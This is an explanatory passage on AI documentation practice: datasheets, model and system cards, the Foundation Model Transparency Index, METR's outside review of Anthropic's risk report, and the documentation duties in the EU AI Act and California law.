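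Karen Boyd (2021) studied how engineers use datasheets in *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data*. She gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and asked them to think aloud while using it to solve a task. Eleven of them also received a datasheet for the dataset. They consulted it, and they mentioned ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. Engineers without the datasheet could also recognise problems, so its main effect was to direct attention to them. The experiment was small, and everyone in the datasheet group had a completed datasheet, which engineers often lack at work.

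Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that prompts data scientists to complete the sections of a model card while they develop the model, especially those on ethics, and helps them check and update the text. It works inside JupyterLab, a program for writing and running code alongside notes. In a laboratory study with 16 participants, people who had the tool thought more deliberately about ethical concerns and about the context in which the model was developed. They also worked in ways that make a card easier to maintain. Like Boyd's experiment, the study observed people during a set task, so it cannot show whether they would keep responding to the prompts after months of use.

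### Documentation written by software

Unlike DocML, which leaves the writing to the author, some tools generate text. Liang and colleagues found 639 environmental impact sections, of which 542 matched the templates of AutoNLP and AutoTrain, two programs that build a model and part of its card. Without these programs, the section would have been rare. Emissions estimates are well suited to automation because software can record the computation as it happens.

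Language models can now draft model and dataset cards. In *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards* (2024), Jiarui Liu and colleagues collected more than 4,800 model cards and 1,400 dataset cards. They also built a system that writes a card by answering a series of questions, retrieving relevant passages from the project's documents before each answer. They rated its cards as more complete, more objective and more faithful to the sources than human-written cards.

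This does not answer the objection of Gebru and colleagues, who wanted dataset makers to reflect on their choices while they could still change them. Liu and colleagues assessed the finished texts, so their results do not show whether developers who receive a ready-made card think less about their data. A language model that works from existing documents also cannot report the results of a test that nobody ran, such as a measurement of errors by age group. It can at best point out the gap. It could still save authors time on questions whose answers are scattered through their papers and code, and it could be combined with DocML's approach of prompting people during development.

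### From model cards to system cards

OpenAI's card for GPT-2, a 2019 language model, was still close to the original proposal. It was a few pages long and cited Mitchell and colleagues. OpenAI named uses it did not support, including any that required the generated text to be true, and published a list of the 1,000 most common web domains in the training data.

OpenAI wrote a system card of about 60 pages for GPT-4 in March 2023. A system card covers the model and the safeguards around it, such as filters and rules of use. The card is long mainly because a general-purpose model has no short list of uses to test. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts look for dangerous behaviour, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, and described how it had tried to reduce the risks. But in the accompanying technical report, it declined to explain how it had assembled the training data, citing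 competition and safety.

System cards are now routine for leading models. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that turns them into trading cards, covers 28 models that nine developers released between April 2025 and September 2026. It lists the system card for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 28,000 words.

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is about 120 pages long. It covers the nine sections of a model card unevenly.

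| Model card section | In Anthropic's system card of May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Model details | Names, developer and main features; no model size or architecture |
| Intended use | A reference to the company's usage policy for prohibited and high-risk uses |
| Factors | No separate section; some results with and without extended reasoning |
| Metrics | Many, such as the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely |
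| Evaluation data | Mostly the company's own tests, with some public ones |
| Training data | The types of source, with no amounts or list of datasets |
| Quantitative analyses | Extensive results on safety; overall scores for social bias |
| Ethical considerations | Long chapters on deception, dangerous abilities and the model's possible welfare |
| Caveats and recommendations | Spread through the chapters |

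Anthropic lists its training data sources as public information from the internet up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, material from contractors and labelling services, data from users who agreed to its use, and data Anthropic generated itself. A reader learns broadly where the data came from, but not which languages or groups of people are rare in it. Most of the additional length covers risks that Mitchell and colleagues did not consider in 2018. Someone choosing a model to screen job applications would find far more about its behaviour in contrived emergencies than about its error rates for different applicants.

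Developers also decide when to publish a card. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without one. The company told Maxwell Zeff of TechCrunch, for *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model's safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. A card followed in mid-April, about three weeks after the public gained access. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none would follow because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". In both cases, whether users had a card when they started using the model depended on how the company classified the release.

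### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, is the most systematic comparison of developers. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, giving one point for each on which a company disclosed enough. The indicators cover the data, labour and computing power used to build a company's main model, the model itself, and its distribution and use. The December 2025 edition is the latest.

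| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | 32 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | 26 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | 14 |

The average score fell from 58 to 41, partly because the group of companies changed. The four companies without a 2024 score include the two lowest scorers. For the nine companies with scores in both years, the average fell from about 55 to 49. Some of this smaller drop may come from changes in the scoring, because the researchers replaced many indicators and made others stricter. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

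In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), training data and computing power were among the least transparent topics, along with how people use the models and what effects this has. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, scored nothing for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies disclosed more about their evaluations, but often not enough for an outsider to repeat them. None adequately reported how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memorization.

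Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all landed in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that leading companies like these want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, which may be better placed than consumers to demand documentation before they buy. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report when the researchers approached them also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

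### An outside check on Anthropic's risk report

The Index measures whether a company discloses something, not whether the disclosure is accurate. Outsiders usually need internal data to judge accuracy. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gained access to such data at Anthropic in 2026.

In August, Anthropic published its second *Risk Report* (2026), which is separate from its system cards and assesses catastrophic risks across its models. One section covers the danger that AI speeds up AI research faster than people can manage. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Anthropic was less definite in a private version, which METR read. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it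 conceded that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, and also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with 1.97 but omitted how close the estimate was to the limit and how uncertain the company was.

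On the same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a newer estimate. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They based this partly on an index that combines many benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other assumptions about task difficulty gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. The team subjectively estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. These figures are for October, so they do not by themselves show that the August estimate was wrong. The difference between the two versions of Anthropic's own report is a better reason to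 question the public wording.

Between 12 August and 29 October, Anthropic gave the evaluators benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with staff. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and the evaluators did not ask to use the unreleased models. METR controlled its own conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, replied that many of the conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. METR noted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

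## Documentation duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes some of this documentation compulsory. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts job applicants' CVs or helps a bank decide on loans. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the company or public body that places the system on the market, and less on the deployer, which uses it. General-purpose models, such as the large language models that other companies build on, have separate rules.

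### The word "datasheets" in Annex IV

Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system must write its technical documentation before the system goes on sale and keep it up to date. The provider must also keep the documentation for ten years, as the law firm Hogan Lovells explains. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the required contents, which include, in point 2(d), data requirements "in terms of datasheets" that describe the training methods and data.

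The word "datasheets" was already in the Commission's proposal of April 2021, three years after the first draft of *Datasheets for Datasets*. Neither the proposal's annex nor the final one cites Gebru and colleagues. Engineers had used the word for decades, so the Act's wording does not prove that its drafters borrowed from the paper. The Act's datasheet also covers more than the paper's, since it describes the provider's training methods as well as the data. *Data documentation*, a guide that matches engineering practices to the Act, still makes the connection, treating point 2(d) as an explicit mention of datasheets for training data.

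| Questions in a dataset datasheet | Matching items in point 2(d) |
|---|---|
| Motivation | none |
| Composition | general description, scope and main characteristics |
| Collection process | provenance; how the provider obtained and selected the data |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | labelling procedures and cleaning methods |
| Uses | none |
| Distribution | none |
| Maintenance | none |

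A provider that trained a system on Labeled Faces in the Wild would have to record that the pictures came from news articles and that software found the faces. Point 2(d) does not require the provider to record whether the people pictured consented or which uses the dataset is unsuitable for. These gaps exist partly because the Act regulates finished systems, while a dataset's datasheet has to serve strangers who may use the data for anything.

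Annex IV matches model cards more closely. It requires the system's version and intended purpose, the test data, the metrics, and the system's capabilities and limitations. It also requires the expected overall accuracy and the accuracy for "specific persons or groups of persons", which amounts to a disaggregated evaluation. It does not require the confidence intervals or the results for combinations of groups that Mitchell and colleagues wanted. The provider must also explain why its metrics suit the system.

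Annex IV also requires much more than a model card does. The file must cover human oversight, cybersecurity, risk management, changes over the system's life and the plan for monitoring it after sale. It must include test logs, and test reports that the people responsible have dated and signed. A signed report gives an authority evidence to examine and a person to question, though it can still mislead, as a model card can.

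### Who receives which document

The Act divides the information among several documents, and most of it never reaches the public.

| Document | Reader | Must the provider publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV file on a high-risk system | authorities and outside assessors | no |
| Article 13 instructions for use | deployers | usually, for the uses listed in Annex III |
| Annex XI file on a general-purpose model | the EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | no |
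| Annex XII information on a general-purpose model | companies that build on the model | no |
| Summary of training content | everyone | yes |

The Article 13 instructions are the closest to a component datasheet because they accompany the product to the people who decide how to use it. The provider must state the system's intended purpose, its measured accuracy, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change that accuracy or create a risk. Where appropriate, the provider must add the system's performance for particular groups and the kind of input it needs. The instructions also cover maintenance and the system's expected lifetime. For most of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment and credit scoring, the provider must upload the instructions to a public EU database, so buyers can read them in advance. Article 26 obliges deployers to follow the instructions. But the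 Act does not require a numerical limit like the amplifier's 150 °C.

Readers of the Annex XII information have more in common with circuit designers, because they build a product from a part that somebody else made. The provider must tell them the model's intended tasks, architecture, number of parameters and acceptable uses, along with the type and origin of the training data. One item, the maximum size of the input (such as the amount of text a language model can take in at once), resembles a rating, and a developer can check a design against it. However, Annex XII does not list test results, and Article 53 requires only in general terms information that gives a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations.

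Like the rating systems for valves, the Act divides responsibility between the maker and the next user. A company that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added detail to this rule in July 2026. The original provider will have to hand over sufficient documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. A statement of out-of-scope use therefore gains legal force, but a cautious company can also use one to avoid disclosing failure modes.

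### General-purpose models

The Annex XI file is fuller than the Annex XII information for companies that build on a model. It covers the training method, the main design choices, the amount and sources of the data, how the provider selected and cleaned the data and checked it for bias, and the computing power and energy used. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk, must also include their evaluation results and describe their adversarial tests. The AI Office can now demand basic facts, such as model size, that several large developers leave out of their public documents. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk don't have to prepare the Annex XI file or the Annex XII information.

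The Model Documentation Form combines the items of both annexes and marks who should receive each one. It is part of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code that summer. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not include the form. Companies that do not sign still have to meet the Act's requirements in some other way. The ODI, a British non-profit that promotes open data, points out in *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency* that signatories do not have to publish the completed form, and it wants public reporting as well.

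Even open-source providers must publish the summary of training content. Under the Commission's template of July 2025, providers name the main public datasets and give more general information about licensed data, users' data and data generated by other models. For text and images collected from the web, they list the top 10% of domains by amount of content, with a shorter list for small companies. OpenAI volunteered a similar list for GPT-2 in 2019. The summary describes the training data as a whole, so it cannot replace a datasheet for each dataset.

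A civil society blueprint for the summary has a closer link to Gebru and colleagues. Warso, Gahntz and Keller (2024), from Open Future and Mozilla, drew on Datasheets for Datasets when they proposed it a year before the official template. In September 2025, the Swiss team behind the open model Apertus went further than the law requires by publishing its documentation under the code alongside its training summary.

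### Application dates and missing standards

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed to tie their start to the availability of standards and other support, with a latest start date for each type of system. The final law sets fixed dates instead.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Documentation and training summaries for new general-purpose models |
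| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce these duties with fines |
| 2 August 2027 | The same duties for general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Annex IV files and Article 13 instructions for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

In December 2026, no provider yet has to keep an Annex IV file, and some may never need one for their current products. If a provider lawfully sells the first unit of a system before the requirements apply, it can keep selling that type without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This exemption helps makers of equipment with a fixed design more than makers of software that is regularly revised. Systems for public authorities have a separate deadline.

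The EU blames the postponement largely on late standards. Annex IV requires a provider to describe its data and report accuracy, but it doesn't specify how to measure whether the data is representative or what level of accuracy is good enough. Harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, should supply that detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements of the Act that the standard covers.

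The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. In October 2025, the two bodies, CEN and CENELEC (2025), decided to set up a small drafting group for six of the most delayed texts and aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. The first arrived in October 2026 and covers quality management, meaning a provider's internal procedures, so it specifies little about what a datasheet or a set of instructions should contain. The others were still in development on 21 October. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, and signing the Code of Practice does not bring the same presumption.

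The draft on datasets could fill several of the gaps in point 2(d). It defines ways to measure whether data is representative, relevant, complete and correct, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence*. The June 2025 version also had sections on releasing, maintaining and retiring a dataset, as Davenport shows in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Those subjects resemble the last two groups of questions in a dataset datasheet. Davenport, who leads the working group, also asks how anyone can standardise a legal phrase such as "strictly necessary".

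Outsiders find it hard to follow this work. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, raised the problem with the Commission, according to her office's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

### Would existing cards be enough?

*TechOps* (Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues, 2025) reviewed existing templates, including dataset datasheets, model cards and IBM's FactSheets, and concluded that none fully meets the Act's requirements. It found the templates too narrow to follow a system from design to monitoring after sale. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) had reached a similar view based on the draft Act. It updated the data and model cards and added two more cards, one for the intended use and one for the system in operation.

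Lucaj and colleagues propose linked templates for data, models and applications. The application's file refers to the documents on its models and datasets instead of repeating them, and each version stays unchanged as a record of the system at that time. The researchers, several of whom work for companies such as Volkswagen and Zalando, revised the templates with engineers, lawyers and managers. They then used them to document a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human outlines in photographs, and a safety system for construction sites. These trials suggest that people can use the templates, but they cannot show that an authority would accept the results, because the duty does not apply yet.

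Model cards that are left incomplete are a more basic obstacle than gaps in the template. Most of the Hugging Face model cards that Liang and colleagues examined had no section on evaluation or limitations. Most of those models are not high-risk systems, so their makers do not need an Annex IV file. But a company that builds a recruitment system on one of them needs a file, and would have to run many of the missing tests itself. So would a company that builds one on a leading commercial model, even if that model has a long system card.

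### Objections about cost and trade secrets

Vera Lúcia Raposo, a legal scholar, objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the July amendments more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly buy time. Cost estimates vary widely. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission expected compliance to cost €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 for certain systems to the Commission. Both estimates cover far more than paperwork.

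The EU lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones, use a simplified documentation form that outside assessors must accept. The form still has to cover every element of Annex IV, so how much work it saves depends on how much detail the Commission lets companies leave out. Hogan Lovells notes that makers of products such as medical devices can also add the AI documentation to the technical file they already keep.

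Providers also worry about exposing trade secrets. OpenAI gave this as one reason for withholding details of GPT-4's training data. The Act addresses the concern mainly by limiting who can read the files. Authorities must keep them confidential, and the public summary has to be comprehensive but not technically detailed. This is a reasonable protection against competitors, but it also prevents independent researchers from using the files to check a provider's public statements.

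### Disclosure laws in California

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets that covers the sources or owners, the number and types of data points, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material. xAI sued to block the law in December 2025, arguing in part that it would expose trade secrets. A second law, SB 53, took effect on the same day and requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a report with each new model, including its intended uses and any restrictions.
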